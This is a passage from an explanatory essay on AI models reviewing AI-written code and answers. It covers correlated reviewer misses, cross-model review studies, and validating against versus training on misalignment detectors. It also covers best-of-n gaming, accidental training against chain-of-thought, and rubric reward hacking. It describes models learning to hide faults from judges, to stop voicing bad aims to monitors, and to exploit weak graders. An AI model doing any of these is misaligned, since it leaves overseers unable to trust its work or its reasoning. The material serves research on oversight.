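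The trajectory matters most when the reviewer needs to know how the author reached a result, as when o3 looked up an existing fix. Putting the trajectory in a new session as material from the user should avoid most of the bias that Khullar and colleagues measured, because the reviewer is no longer continuing its own conversation. But the author's arguments in the trajectory remain just as persuasive. A developer can reduce that risk by giving the reviewer the commands, file changes and outputs without the author's commentary, although code comments may still contain some of those arguments.

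The order in which a reviewer receives material can matter as well as the selection. A reviewer could write down its findings from the specification, the code and the running program before reading the author's reasons. Suppose the agent with the lookup table describes it as a cache that speeds up common queries. A reviewer that reads this first might accept it, since real databases do store results for reuse. A reviewer that has already searched the program for code to join two tables and found none would know that the program cannot compute the results it supposedly caches.

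## Whether a different model makes an independent reviewer

When the reviewer and the author are the same model, they share blind spots, and a fresh session doesn't remove them. Another company's model might not share them, but how much it helps depends on how often the two models miss the same faults. Knowing each model's miss rate isn't enough to work that out.

### Why miss rates can't be multiplied

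Suppose a model misses 30% of the faults when it reviews its company's code. If the same model reviews the code twice, the share of faults missed by both reviews would be 9% (30% of 30%) only if every fault is equally hard to find.

Let *t* be the chance that the reviewer misses a particular fault. In the database example, *t* is low for the lookup table and much higher for the missing shared record. Two separate sessions of one model have the same *t* for a given fault, so they both miss it with probability *t* × *t*. Averaged over all faults:

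both miss = mean of t² = (mean of t)² + variance of t

The variance measures how much *t* differs from fault to fault. It is never negative, so multiplying the miss rates can only make two reviews look safer than they are.

Suppose *t* is 0.05 for half the faults and 0.55 for the other half. Both reviews then miss 0.25% of the easy faults and 30.25% of the hard ones, or 15.25% overall. Multiplying the mean miss rate, 0.30, by itself gives only 9%. The difference is the variance of *t*, 0.0625. A fault that one review missed is probably a hard one, so the other review misses it 51% of the time instead of 30%.

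Adding more sessions helps less than one would expect. A third session reduces the share of faults that every review misses to 8.3%, whereas multiplying the miss rates would give 2.7%. No number of sessions will catch a fault with *t* = 1, such as the row order that breaks the accountant's spreadsheet.

For two different reviewers, A and B, the variance becomes a covariance:

both miss = (mean of t_A × mean of t_B) + covariance of t_A and t_B

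The covariance is positive if A and B tend to miss the same faults, and negative if each tends to catch the faults the other misses. The table pairs the reviewer from the example with five possible partners.

| Partner | Misses, A's easy faults | Misses, A's hard faults | Misses overall | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same model again | 5% | 55% | 30% | 15.25% |
| Slightly different strengths | 15% | 45% | 30% | 12.75% |
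| Equally good at everything | 30% | 30% | 30% | 9% |
| Opposite strengths | 55% | 5% | 30% | 2.75% |
| Different but weak | 90% | 50% | 70% | 16% |

The last partner has a negative covariance with A, but it misses so much that pairing A with a second session of itself would work better.

The formula also applies to a test suite followed by a reviewer, and to the panels of judges from several developers that some researchers use to measure training.

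### Programmers who worked separately

These formulas come from research on N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately and a computer runs all the versions and uses the majority answer. Engineers proposed the method in 1978, and Airbus used two separately written programs to control the slats and flaps of the A310. Extra versions were too expensive for most other purposes. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) points out that language models have made extra versions cheap enough that people are experimenting with the method again.

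The method's supporters assumed that separate teams would make unrelated mistakes. Knight and Leveson (1986) tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at two universities, in Virginia and California, wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor. They were told not to discuss the project with each other, and each version had to pass 200 random tests to be accepted. Knight and Leveson then ran every version on a million more tests and compared its output with that of a trusted reference program.

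Six versions never failed, and the worst was right more than 99% of the time. But on 1,255 tests, at least two versions failed together. If the versions had failed independently at the same rates, this would have happened on about 126 tests. On two tests, eight versions failed together.

Sharing a university did not explain this, since each of the common faults that Knight and Leveson first analyzed involved versions from both universities. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because computers round numbers. More than one programmer forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees, as well as when it is zero.

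The task was small, and most of the students had little professional experience. Some supporters of N-version programming criticized the experiment, and Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. But Littlewood, Popov and Strigini write in *Modelling software design diversity* (2001) that later experiments had similar results. They also point out that the extra versions were still useful. On average, a majority vote among three of the students' programs was ten times as reliable as one program, although some groups of three did worse than some single programs.

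Eckhardt and Lee published a model in 1985 that explains why working separately isn't enough to make failures independent. In their model, *t* is the chance that a randomly chosen programmer's version fails on a particular input. Some inputs are hard for nearly everyone, so versions fail together on those inputs even if the programmers never influence each other. The variance formula comes from this variation in difficulty.

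In *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (1989), Littlewood and Miller extended the model to teams that use different methods, which gives the covariance formula. The correlation they calculated was positive for Knight and Leveson's data and negative for a second experiment, which used planted errors and was rather contrived. A negative covariance is therefore possible, but Littlewood and colleagues see no way to justify assuming one in a real project. They think developers have to measure how dependent two versions are.

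### Language models also share mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the multiple-choice answers of hundreds of models. On HELM, a Stanford leaderboard with 71 models, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Each question had three wrong answers, so random choices would have matched a third of the time. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for random choices.

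On HELM, sharing a developer added about 2 points to two models' rate of agreement, while an increase of one standard deviation in either model's accuracy added more than 5. If more accurate models still agree more often, another company's model could become a less independent reviewer as both companies' models improve.

Shared wrong answers matter most when a reviewer checks work by solving the problem itself. If it makes the same mistake as the author, it approves the wrong answer. Kim and colleagues simulated such judges and found that each one overstated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from its own company.

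These figures can't be used directly in the formula, because they cover only questions that both models got wrong and don't measure how often both were wrong. A multiple-choice question may also have one especially tempting wrong answer, which would increase agreement.

In a more recent programming study, *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) gave ten models 280 chains of 20 coding requests, in which each request builds on the code from the previous ones. The models came from four developers and included Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. If their failures had been independent, the expected number of chains that all ten models failed on the first attempt would have been less than one. The actual number was about 45, or 16%. Stronger models generally completed the same requests as weaker ones, plus some more.

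Some of those shared failures may come from flaws in the benchmark. Its specifications were written by models from the hidden tests and have not yet been reviewed by a person. If a specification leaves out something the tests require, every model is likely to fail. The result also covers only writing code, and two models that fail at the same tasks could still notice different faults when they review.

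### Two reviews of the same work

Song's follow-up to Cross-Context Review directly measured joint misses among reviewers, using the same 30 pieces of work and 150 planted errors. Each of the ten conditions had three reviews of every piece, for a total of 900 sessions. Four conditions reused Claude's reviews from the first study. In the other six, the reviewer was GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro or Gemini 2.5 Flash, each with and without the original request.

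No outside model alone had a significantly higher F1 score than Claude in a fresh session. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the cheapest of the three, had a slightly lower one. Song then compared pairs of reviews in which neither reviewer had the request:

| Two reviews | Planted errors found by either |
|---|---|
| Claude and Claude | 64 of 150 (42.7%) |
| Claude and GPT-5.4 | 85 of 150 (56.7%) |
| GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 | 76 of 145 (52.4%) |

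The last row leaves out one piece of work because a GPT-5.4 session failed on it. The mixed pair found 82 errors in the remaining 29 pieces.

The mixed pair's advantage over two Claude reviews was statistically significant. Its advantage over two GPT-5.4 reviews was only 4 points, and the data are compatible with anything from a 2-point loss to a 10-point gain.

The two models tended to miss the same errors. In the mixed pair, Claude found 56 errors and GPT-5.4 found 64, including 35 that both models found. If their misses had been independent, both would have missed about 54 errors, but both missed 65. Adding a review by Gemini 2.5 Pro raised the share of errors found by at least one model only from 56.7% to 58.0%.

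Some features of the study could exaggerate the benefit of mixing. Song's main comparison used Claude's best run, which found 56 errors, while the other two found 37 and 29. With other combinations of runs, the mixed pair found as few as 44.7%. Claude's reviews were in English and the answer list was in Korean, which may have lowered Claude's score, as in the first study. GPT-5.4 also ran in an agent that could read files in its working directory, so it could have read the answer list if the list was there. Song has no record of which directory was used, though none of GPT-5.4's findings mentioned the list.

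Song also checked public results from an older error-detection benchmark. There, the mixed pair found only half a point more than two reviews by the same model, a difference indistinguishable from zero.

### Strength or difference?

In this experiment, GPT-5.4 found more errors than Claude. Its single review in the mixed pair found 64, as many as the two Claude reviews combined. Replacing one Claude review with a GPT-5.4 review therefore makes the pair more varied and also gives it a stronger reviewer.

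The formula shows why beating two Claude reviews proves little. The square of (t_A − t_B) can't be negative, and it follows that

mean of (t_A × t_B) ≤ half of (mean of t_A² + mean of t_B²)

A mixed pair should on average miss no more errors than the midpoint of what the two same-model pairs miss. In Song's study, two Claude reviews found about 43% of the errors and two GPT-5.4 reviews found about 52%, so the mixed pair should have found at least 48%. It would probably have beaten two Claude reviews even if GPT-5.4 were just a better reviewer with the same blind spots. Comparing it with two GPT-5.4 reviews is more informative. The mixed pair found more errors than they did, but not by enough to rule out chance.

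The results by type of work are also slight evidence of a real difference. All six outside conditions had higher F1 scores than all four Claude conditions on the technical tutorials, while Claude in a fresh session had the highest score on code. But Claude led on code because it raised fewer false alarms, and GPT-5.4 with the request found slightly more of the planted errors there too.

To tell whether a reviewer helps because it is stronger or because it is a different model, a study has to use each model as both author and reviewer. *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) did this with Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 on 116 programming-contest problems. The reviewer read the problem and the author's draft, could not run code, and had to return a final program. The table shows the share of these final programs that passed hidden tests.

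| Author | No review | Claude reviews | GPT-5.5 reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |

Claude was the better reviewer whether Claude or GPT-5.5 wrote the program. Averaged over the two authors, programs passed 90.5% of the time after Claude reviewed them and 83.6% after GPT-5.5 did. They passed 86.2% of the time when the author and reviewer were different models and 87.9% when they were the same. So the reviewer's strength had a clear effect, but the results give no sign that using a different model as the reviewer helped.

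The experiment is small, though, and it tests models' ability to rewrite a draft as well as to find faults. GPT-5.5 fixed 3 of Claude's failed programs but broke 13 that had worked. In one of those, it replaced a correct method for calculating medians with a faulty one. A reviewer that could only accept or reject the draft would not have introduced these errors. Xiang and colleagues also caution that their design can't fully separate the effect of which model reviews which from the effect of the two models' different starting abilities.

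### Ten authors and ten reviewers

Cuadron and Gupta ran a much larger experiment of this kind. They collected 109 wrong implementations by each of their ten models, and paired each one with a correct implementation of the same request by the same model. All ten models then reviewed all the implementations, for a total of 21,800 reviews. The reviewers did not know who had written the code, and they could write and run tests. These are the results for five of them:

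| Reviewer | Wrong code accepted | Correct code rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 77% | 8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 93% | 1% |
| Kimi K3 | 92% | 4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55% | 42% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 40% | 58% |

Claude Opus 5.5 was the best of the ten models at telling wrong code from correct code, but it judged both members of a pair correctly only 19% of the time. GPT-6 Astra rejected much more of the wrong code than Claude Opus 5.5 did, but it rejected nearly as much of the correct code as of the wrong code.

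These results are far worse than those in EvilGenie, where judges rarely missed hard-coded answers in short programs. The faults here were ordinary mistakes in larger projects that their authors had not noticed. Gaps in the specifications may also explain some of the misses.

With miss rates this high, independence hardly matters. Claude Fable 5 and Kimi K3 come from different companies, but if they accept 93% and 92% of the wrong code, at least 85% of it must get past both, however different their blind spots are.

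In the experiment, the three GPT reviewers caught a larger share of the faults in other models' code than in their own, but much of that apparent gain came from being stricter with unfamiliar code in general. They accepted between 68% and 82% of their own wrong code and only 37% to 52% of other models' wrong code. They also rejected 45% to 61% of other models' correct code, compared with 14% to 34% of their own. A developer could get a similar effect by telling a same-model reviewer to reject more.

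Claude Opus 5.5 may be an exception. It accepted 91% of its own wrong code and 75% of other models', and it rejected so little correct code overall that strictness can't explain the whole difference. It may be worse at spotting its own mistakes than other models' mistakes. But Opus 5.5 was also the strongest author, so its remaining mistakes may be harder for any reviewer to spot.

### An experiment that would settle it

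Cuadron and Gupta's design could almost separate the effect of a reviewer's strength from the effect of using a different model, but each model reviewed each implementation only once. The study therefore has no pairs of reviews by the same model to compare with pairs by different models. Song repeated the reviews but used only one author, and suggests an experiment that varies the author, the reviewer and the reviewer's context separately.

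A decisive experiment would combine the two. Several models would each write part of the work, and each would review all of it at least twice in separate sessions. The researchers would record which reviews missed each fault, then check whether a pair of reviews from two different models misses fewer faults than two reviews from either model alone, at the same rate of false alarms. The faults should be ones the models made while writing, because planted errors may not match any model's blind spots.

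For now, a developer who can pay for only one review should use whichever model reviews better, even if that model also wrote the code. A developer who can pay for two but doesn't know which model is better can reasonably hedge by getting one from each, since the mixed pair should do at least as well as the average of the two same-model pairs.

A company can also measure the overlap by running both reviewers on old code with known faults and counting the faults that both miss. The test should include faults that users reported after release. If it contains only faults that earlier reviews caught, it will leave out the ones that every reviewer tends to miss, and the two models will look more independent than they are.

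## Selecting with a judge compared with training on its verdicts

A company can use a reviewer's verdicts to discard rejected work or to train the author to earn better verdicts. Both methods end with work that passes, but the AI safety researcher Matt MacDermott argued that the results can be very different in his March 2025 post *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different to training against one*.

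### Drawing again until something passes

MacDermott's example is about whole models rather than single programs. A developer has a list of training recipes, a tenth of which produce good models, meaning models that really have the aims the developer wanted. The developer also has a test that 90% of good models pass and 90% of bad models fail. However, for any bad model that fails, a small change to the weights would make it pass and leave it just as bad.

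Suppose the developer picks a recipe at random, throws the model away if it fails the test, and picks again. Out of every 1,000 models, 100 are good, and 90 of those pass. Of the 900 bad models, 90 also pass. A passing model therefore has an even chance of being good, as Bayes' rule confirms:

P(good | pass) = (0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 0.09 / 0.18 = 50%

Only 18% of models pass, so the developer has to train about 5.6 models on average (1 / 0.18) to get one that does. The first ten models all fail about one time in seven.

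If the developer trains against the test by adding a penalty for failing it, the calculation no longer applies, because the result is not a random draw from the models that pass. Training changes the weights until the penalty goes away, and for a bad model the smallest change that does this is one that hides the fault. If this always happens, every bad model passes and the chance of a good one stays near 10%. MacDermott thinks this outcome is likely but can't prove it, because it depends on the path that training takes. As Rohan Subramani explains in *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* (2026), discarding models that fail avoids the problem because it doesn't push any model towards hiding its faults.

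MacDermott also compares two people who each want to give a million pounds to someone who speaks French. Alice stops strangers and asks them to translate one sentence, and the first to manage it almost certainly speaks French. Bob uses the same test but advertises the prize and the sentence on a poster, so people who don't speak French look up the translation on their way to him.

The 50% figure depends on a fairly good test and a fairly good list of recipes. MacDermott gives a weaker case in which one recipe in a hundred works and good models are only twice as likely to pass as bad ones. The odds improve from 1:99 to 2:99, so a passing model has about a 2% chance of being good. If the tests' mistakes were unrelated, passing seven such tests would multiply the original odds by 128 and raise the chance to 56%. But tests for the same fault tend to miss the same cases, as reviewers do, so the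 real improvement would be smaller.

### What the 50% depends on

The calculation assumes that recipes succeed or fail independently. Recipes from one laboratory probably share data, methods and mistaken beliefs, so they may well fail together. In the extreme case, there is a one-in-ten chance that every recipe works, and otherwise none does. The number of failed models is then evidence about whether the next one works.

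| Models that failed before one passed | Chance the passing model is good, if recipes are independent | Chance if all recipes work or none do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 50% | 10% |
| 2 | 50% | 1.2% |

A developer in the last column who keeps drawing models until one passes gains nothing overall. One eventually passes whether the recipes work or not, so the chance of a good model is 10%, the same as without a test. In a milder case, where there is an even chance that a fifth of the recipes work and an even chance that none do, drawing until a model passes gives a good one about 35% of the time. In both cases, a developer who has discarded several models should be more suspicious of the one that passes.

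Real developers also don't pick the next recipe at random. They try recipes similar to those that produced high-scoring models, and they usually want the highest score rather than any pass. MacDermott accepts that this makes ordinary validation less clean than his example, but he thinks it is still much closer to random drawing than to training. He points out that machine learning researchers overfit far less to their validation data than to their training data. That is reassuring about a few dozen attempts, but less so about an automated search that makes thousands of small changes and keeps those that raise the judge's score.

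Subramani quotes Beren Millidge's suggestion to borrow a correction from statistics and make the test stricter with each attempt. The simplest version, the Bonferroni correction, divides the acceptable error rate by the number of attempts. A developer who plans to test 20 models and accepts a 10% risk of passing any bad one would need a test that passes at most 0.5% of bad models. MacDermott's test passes 10% of them, far above that limit.

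The pass rates may also be out of date. A developer can only measure them on models whose faults are already known, which are mostly older and weaker. A newer model may recognize the test, or its training data may describe it. If the share of bad models that pass rises from 10% to 30%, the chance that a passing model is good drops from 50% to 25%, even if nobody has trained on the test.

### Best-of-n selection

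Few developers can afford to discard five large models to get one. Selection costs much less when the candidates are single outputs, such as drafts of the database program. In *best-of-n* selection, a model writes n drafts, a judge scores them, and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. The weights don't change, so the model can't learn the judge's weaknesses, but the developer still picks the top-scoring draft rather than accepting any draft that passes. The method therefore falls between MacDermott's two cases.

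Researchers measure how far selection moves a model's output with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For each selected draft, they take the logarithm of how many times likelier selection made it, then average over all selected drafts. Let u be a draft's rank, the share of the model's drafts that the judge scores lower. The best of n drafts ranks below u only if all n do, which has probability uⁿ. Selection therefore makes a draft of rank u about n × uⁿ⁻¹ times as likely as before. Averaging the logarithm of this factor gives

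KL divergence ≤ log n − (n − 1)/n

where log is the natural logarithm. The bound is 0.64 for n = 4 and 3.62 for n = 100, which means that selection makes a typical chosen draft about 1.9 times as likely in the first case and 37 times as likely in the second. Going from 4 drafts to 100 costs 25 times as much but adds only about 3 to the divergence.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that this formula, which many papers had treated as exact, is only an upper bound. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, where the divergence cannot exceed log 2 (about 0.69) however large n gets. The formula is nearly exact when the model is unlikely to write the same thing twice, as with long programs. Mroueh (2024) derived similar bounds for other measures of divergence in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For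 Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*.

Best-of-n also can't make any draft more than n times as likely, because the judge can only pick from drafts the model writes. This limit matters more for gaming. If a model writes a certain cheat once in a million drafts, choosing the best of 100 will produce it at most once in 10,000 selections, even if the judge always ranks it first. Discarding drafts until one passes can make a draft more likely by at most a factor of the average number of draws, which is 5.6 in MacDermott's example.

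Training has no such limit. Reinforcement learning often includes a penalty on the KL divergence from the original model, but that penalty controls only the average change. A trained model could in principle use the one-in-a-million cheat about 30% of the time with a divergence no higher than 3.62, the value for best-of-100.

### When a larger n makes things worse

Suppose instead that a cheat is already fairly common. 1% of an agent's drafts are worthless cheats that the judge ranks above everything else, and the judge ranks the other 99% correctly. The quality of an honest draft equals its rank, from 0 for the worst to just under 1 for the best.

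| Drafts (n) | KL bound | Selected drafts that are cheats | Average quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1% | 0.49 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 4% | 0.76 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 10% | 0.81 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 63% | 0.36 |

Quality peaks at about ten drafts. With a hundred, the developer usually gets a draft that cheats and would do better to take the first one without reading it. The judge's score keeps rising as drafts are added, so the developer can't tell from the score alone when to stop.

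Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value. They prove that, under fairly general conditions, true quality either moves in one direction throughout as n increases or reverses once. This makes the best n easy to search for, and their method, HedgeTune, does so. But HedgeTune requires true quality scores for a sample of outputs as well as the judge's scores, so someone still has to supply verdicts more trustworthy than the judge's.

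A developer can also make the selection less aggressive. Soft best-of-n, which Khalaf and colleagues also tested, picks one of the n drafts at random but gives higher-scoring drafts a better chance. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) also tries to limit gaming in best-of-n without retraining the judge. The simplest option is to accept any draft that clears a threshold. In the example above, a developer who takes the first draft that the judge ranks in the top half gets an average quality of 0.73 and a cheat only 2% of the time, and needs two drafts on average.

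Selection turns into training if the developer trains the model on the selected drafts. Beirami and colleagues mention that Meta did this with Llama 2, fine-tuning the model on outputs chosen by best-of-n. The judge assigned no rewards during fine-tuning, but its preferences still changed the weights, so it was no longer a held-out judge.

### The case for training on a judge

MacDermott's critics mostly accept his arithmetic. They object that developers have to train on imperfect judges, and that the results so far are not as bad as his example suggests.

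Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, argues in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* that all training rewards some proxy for what developers want, so he sees no principle that allows some proxies and forbids others. He thinks experiments should determine which ones are safe to train on. Subramani, who posts as RohanS, founded the AI safety lab Aether and now makes grants at Coefficient Giving. He points out that the standard methods for making models helpful and harmless already reward outputs that look good to a human or AI judge. He thinks the resulting models are fairly well aligned, with reward hacking and careless work as important exceptions.

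Nanda also questions the assumption that training will teach a model to disguise bad work. Training tends to take the easiest route to a higher score, so if good behavior is easy to learn, a judge only has to be harder to fool than the work is to do properly. This suggests that training on a judge's verdicts is most dangerous for tasks the model can't yet do. For example, training on an average reviewer's verdicts may teach an agent to write a real database if it is capable of writing one, but otherwise the agent can only learn to get past the reviewer.

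A pseudonymous commenter on MacDermott's post, dil leik og, objected that holding a judge back is not always better, because training on it can also produce more good models. Both effects appear in the odds form of Bayes' rule:

odds that a passing model is good = odds before the test × (share of good models that pass / share of bad models that pass)

In MacDermott's example, holding the test back from training and using it to select a model raises the odds that the model is good ninefold, from 1:9 to 1:1. Suppose instead that the developer trains on the test, which raises the share of good models from 10% to 60% but makes the test useless because every model now passes. The developer then has a 60% chance of a good model instead of 50%, and needs one training run instead of an average of 5.6. If training raises the share only to 30%, holding the test back is better.

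A developer with the budget for only one run who keeps the test out of training gets a passing model just 18% of the time. Training on the test is attractive in that position because it guarantees a pass, but the developer then loses the chance to learn from a failed test that the model shouldn't be released.

*When should we train against a scheming monitor?*, a post about detecting models that hide their real aims, sorts models into good ones, bad ones that a detector catches and bad ones that it misses. Discarding the caught models leaves the ratio of good models to missed ones unchanged, while training on the detector multiplies that ratio by some factor R. Training therefore gives a better ratio than discarding if R is above 1 and a worse one if R is below 1. In MacDermott's pessimistic outcome, the ratio falls from 1:1 to 1:9, so R is one ninth.

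The post itself sets a higher bar. Its author worries most about missed models, and training on the detector can turn caught models into missed ones. For the chance of a missed model not to rise at all,

R ≥ 1 + (share of bad models caught / share of good models)

If 10% of models are good, 81% are bad and caught, and 9% are bad and missed, R has to be at least 9.1. The more often the detector goes off, the stronger the case against training on it, though a developer with a long list of detected faults might expect the opposite. This threshold makes sense for a developer who would otherwise keep the caught models under guard or study them, but an R above 1 is enough for one who would otherwise discard them and draw again.

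Subramani thinks that several strong judges with different weaknesses may be safe to train on together, because behaving well could be easier to learn than fooling all of them. He cites a few experiments with judges in the reward that suggest this, though the results depend heavily on how good the judges are. He would also avoid simply penalizing whatever a judge catches. Developers could instead fix the task that made cheating possible, or work out which principle the model broke and train it to follow that principle more generally.

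### Finding out which one happened

A developer cannot use these arguments to determine what R was in a particular training run. After training on a judge, the judge detects fewer faults whether the model has improved or has learned to hide its faults. To distinguish the two, the developer needs another judge that was not used in training and has different blind spots from the one that was.

In a comment on Nanda's post, the researcher Bronson Schoen wrote that he sees having a held-out detector as the central issue and doubts that companies will insist on one. In his experience, they assume a useful technique is safe until somebody proves otherwise, when the company that wants to use it should have to prove it safe. Nanda replied that "held-out detector" covers many tools, including probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal activity. If training defeats one probe,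 another kind of probe or a different method might still work. He is less worried about training against a fixed probe, since researchers can build a new one afterwards, than about replacing the probe every hundred training steps, which would teach the model to resist probes in general.

So whether a judge counts as held out is a matter of degree. A new judge that uses the same model and nearly the same instructions as the old one has never been part of training, but it probably shares most of the old one's blind spots. *When should we train against a scheming monitor?* suggests estimating R by training on some detectors and testing with others that seem unrelated. A commenter replied that researchers don't yet have enough unrelated detectors to do this. The commenter also warned that companies have an incentive to declare success and are hard to contradict once they have trained away the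 most obvious sign of trouble.

Subramani agrees that developers should keep some judges in reserve, but doesn't think they always must. He points out that parents don't avoid teaching a child good manners in some situations just to find out whether the other lessons worked. He admits the analogy is imperfect. Parents get years of evidence from situations they never planned, whereas a company may have to decide within weeks whether to release a model.

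Many researchers would keep a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering, out of training. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) advises AI companies, other things being equal, not to train this reasoning to "look nice". This has proved difficult even for companies that intend to avoid it. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, a technical error exposed the reasoning to the training judge and went unnoticed long enough to affect both Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. A separate, smaller error had already affected Opus 4.6.

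OpenAI had a similar accident, in which the affected grader handled 1.5% of the training trajectories for GPT-5.4 Thinking. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* describes how even this could do harm. If a model mentioned a bad aim in one trajectory in a thousand, and the grader penalized only those mentions, the penalty would affect 15 trajectories in every million. The model could still learn to stop mentioning the aim, and an overall measure of how readable its reasoning is would not change. OpenAI's staff told the reviewer that they thought this unlikely but could not share their reasons. A company that relies on a held-out judge therefore needs to check its training code for leaks, since a leak may not show up in the judge's results.

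### One judge for training and another for release

OpenAI uses separate judges for a more practical reason. Trębacz and colleagues argue that scoring code during training and commenting on people's pull requests are different jobs, and that a single system could fail at both.

A judge used during training is meant to catch as many mistakes as possible, even if it raises more false alarms. It can also use additional information about each task to check whether the code follows the instructions exactly. The released reviewer usually has to guess from incomplete descriptions what the developer wanted, and people will stop using it if it guesses wrong too often. It therefore needs high precision, even if it misses more mistakes.

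Their formula for the value of a comment shows how far apart the two standards can be:

value = P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose a correct comment saves an hour, every comment takes five minutes to check, and a false alarm wastes another fifteen. A comment is then worth posting only if it has at least a 27% chance of being right. In training, nobody has to check each comment, and if a false alarm does as much harm as two lost minutes, a 4% chance is enough. The real figures are unknown, and false alarms in training still do harm. Trębacz and colleagues warn that a model trained too hard on its judge's verdicts may produce overly cautious or stylized code, which makes later review harder.

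Using two judges doesn't by itself make the released reviewer independent. One OpenAI model both writes and reviews the code, so training it to write also changes the weights it uses to review. Trębacz and colleagues say they watch for signs that the model is learning to avoid its own checks. They have no direct measure of this, so they compare the reviewer's comments on Codex's code with its comments on human code, and so far they consider the reviewer similarly effective on both.

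That comparison could miss the failure they are looking for. If Codex learned to write faults that its reviewer overlooks, the reviewer would find fewer faults and the code would appear to have improved. Bugs that surface after a change is merged are better evidence, because users and system failures reveal them independently of the reviewer. Trębacz and colleagues report that fewer merged changes now need later fixes, but they give no figures.

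## What happens when the judge supplies the reward

MacDermott's Bayesian argument is a reason to expect trouble when developers train a model on a judge's verdicts, but it doesn't show how much to expect. Several groups measured this in 2026 by letting one judge set the reward and using a held-out judge to check whether the model's work had really improved.

### Rubrics as rewards

A test suite can score a program, but it can't score medical advice. For tasks like this, developers often write a rubric for each prompt and have a model judge mark every criterion as met or not met. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, turn the marks into a reward:

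reward = (weight of desirable criteria met + weight of undesirable criteria avoided) / total weight

Every weight counts as a positive number here, so the reward runs from 0 to 1.

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses rubrics from a collection called RubricHub. It reproduces a 16-criterion rubric for a question about the age at which children usually get nursemaid's elbow, a partial dislocation of the elbow. Most parents would be happy with a one-sentence answer. Several criteria check for the right ages, and two require a short, focused answer. Others require a section titled "Upper Age Limit", a numbered list of at least three anatomical causes, and two medical synonyms that each appear at least twice.

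Suppose a simpler rubric gives 5 points for the right ages, 3 for a list of causes, and 2 for leaving out unrequested treatment advice. An answer that gives only the ages earns (5 + 0 + 2) / 10, or 0.7. Adding a list of causes raises the reward to 1.0 even if one of the causes is false, because no criterion covers whether the causes are true.

The model writes 16 answers to each prompt, and training reinforces those that score above the group's average. If answers with lists keep scoring above that average, the model learns to write lists.

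### A weak judge and a strong one

Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, separately on 12,519 medical prompts and 19,806 science prompts. For each subject, they did one run with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and one with a strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B. A held-out panel of three models from different developers (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) then graded the answers with the same rubrics.

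Every 25 training steps, the model answered 300 test prompts. The researchers looked for newly credited criteria, meaning those that the training judge marked as met but had marked as unmet 25 steps earlier. They then calculated

exploitation rate = weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel models reject / weight of all newly credited criteria

| Subject and training judge | Judge's agreement with the panel before training | Exploitation rate during training |
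|---|---|---|
| Medicine, weak judge | 82.9% | rose from 39% to 65% |
| Science, weak judge | 75.8% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| Medicine, strong judge | 92.1% | stayed at 15–21% |
| Science, strong judge | 92.1% | stayed at 19–28% |

By the end of the medical run with the weak judge, about two thirds of the new credit was for things that no panel model could find in the answers. The weak judge's reward rose throughout, while the panel's score levelled off. Larger versions of the model, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, showed the same rise of about 25 points in medicine.

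The rise in the rate is better evidence of gaming than its level. An inconsistent judge would newly credit some criteria by mistake even if the model hadn't changed, so the rate would be above zero without any gaming. Some of the 15–28% may also be the panel's mistakes, since models from different developers often make the same ones. When Mahmoud and colleagues compared all the judges with human experts on another set of answers, the strong judge did about as well as the panel's members.

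HealthBench, a separate benchmark of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, supports the main result. GPT-4.1, which was neither a training judge nor on the panel, graded the answers. The model trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The model trained with the strong judge improved for longer and kept nearly all of its gain.

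Mahmoud and colleagues also used a model to sort 53,447 wrongly credited criteria by type of error. In 36% of cases, the criterion had several parts and the judge accepted an answer that met only some of them. In 35%, the judge gave credit for something the answer only implied or left out. In the remaining 29%, the answer was on the right topic but did not make the required claim. The weak judge made about seven times as many errors as the strong one, but the three types occurred in nearly the same proportions for both.

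### When the rubric is the problem

The panel then compared answers from before and after the medical training that used the strong judge. With the rubrics, the panel preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts. Without them, the same three models preferred the original model's answers on 78.4%.

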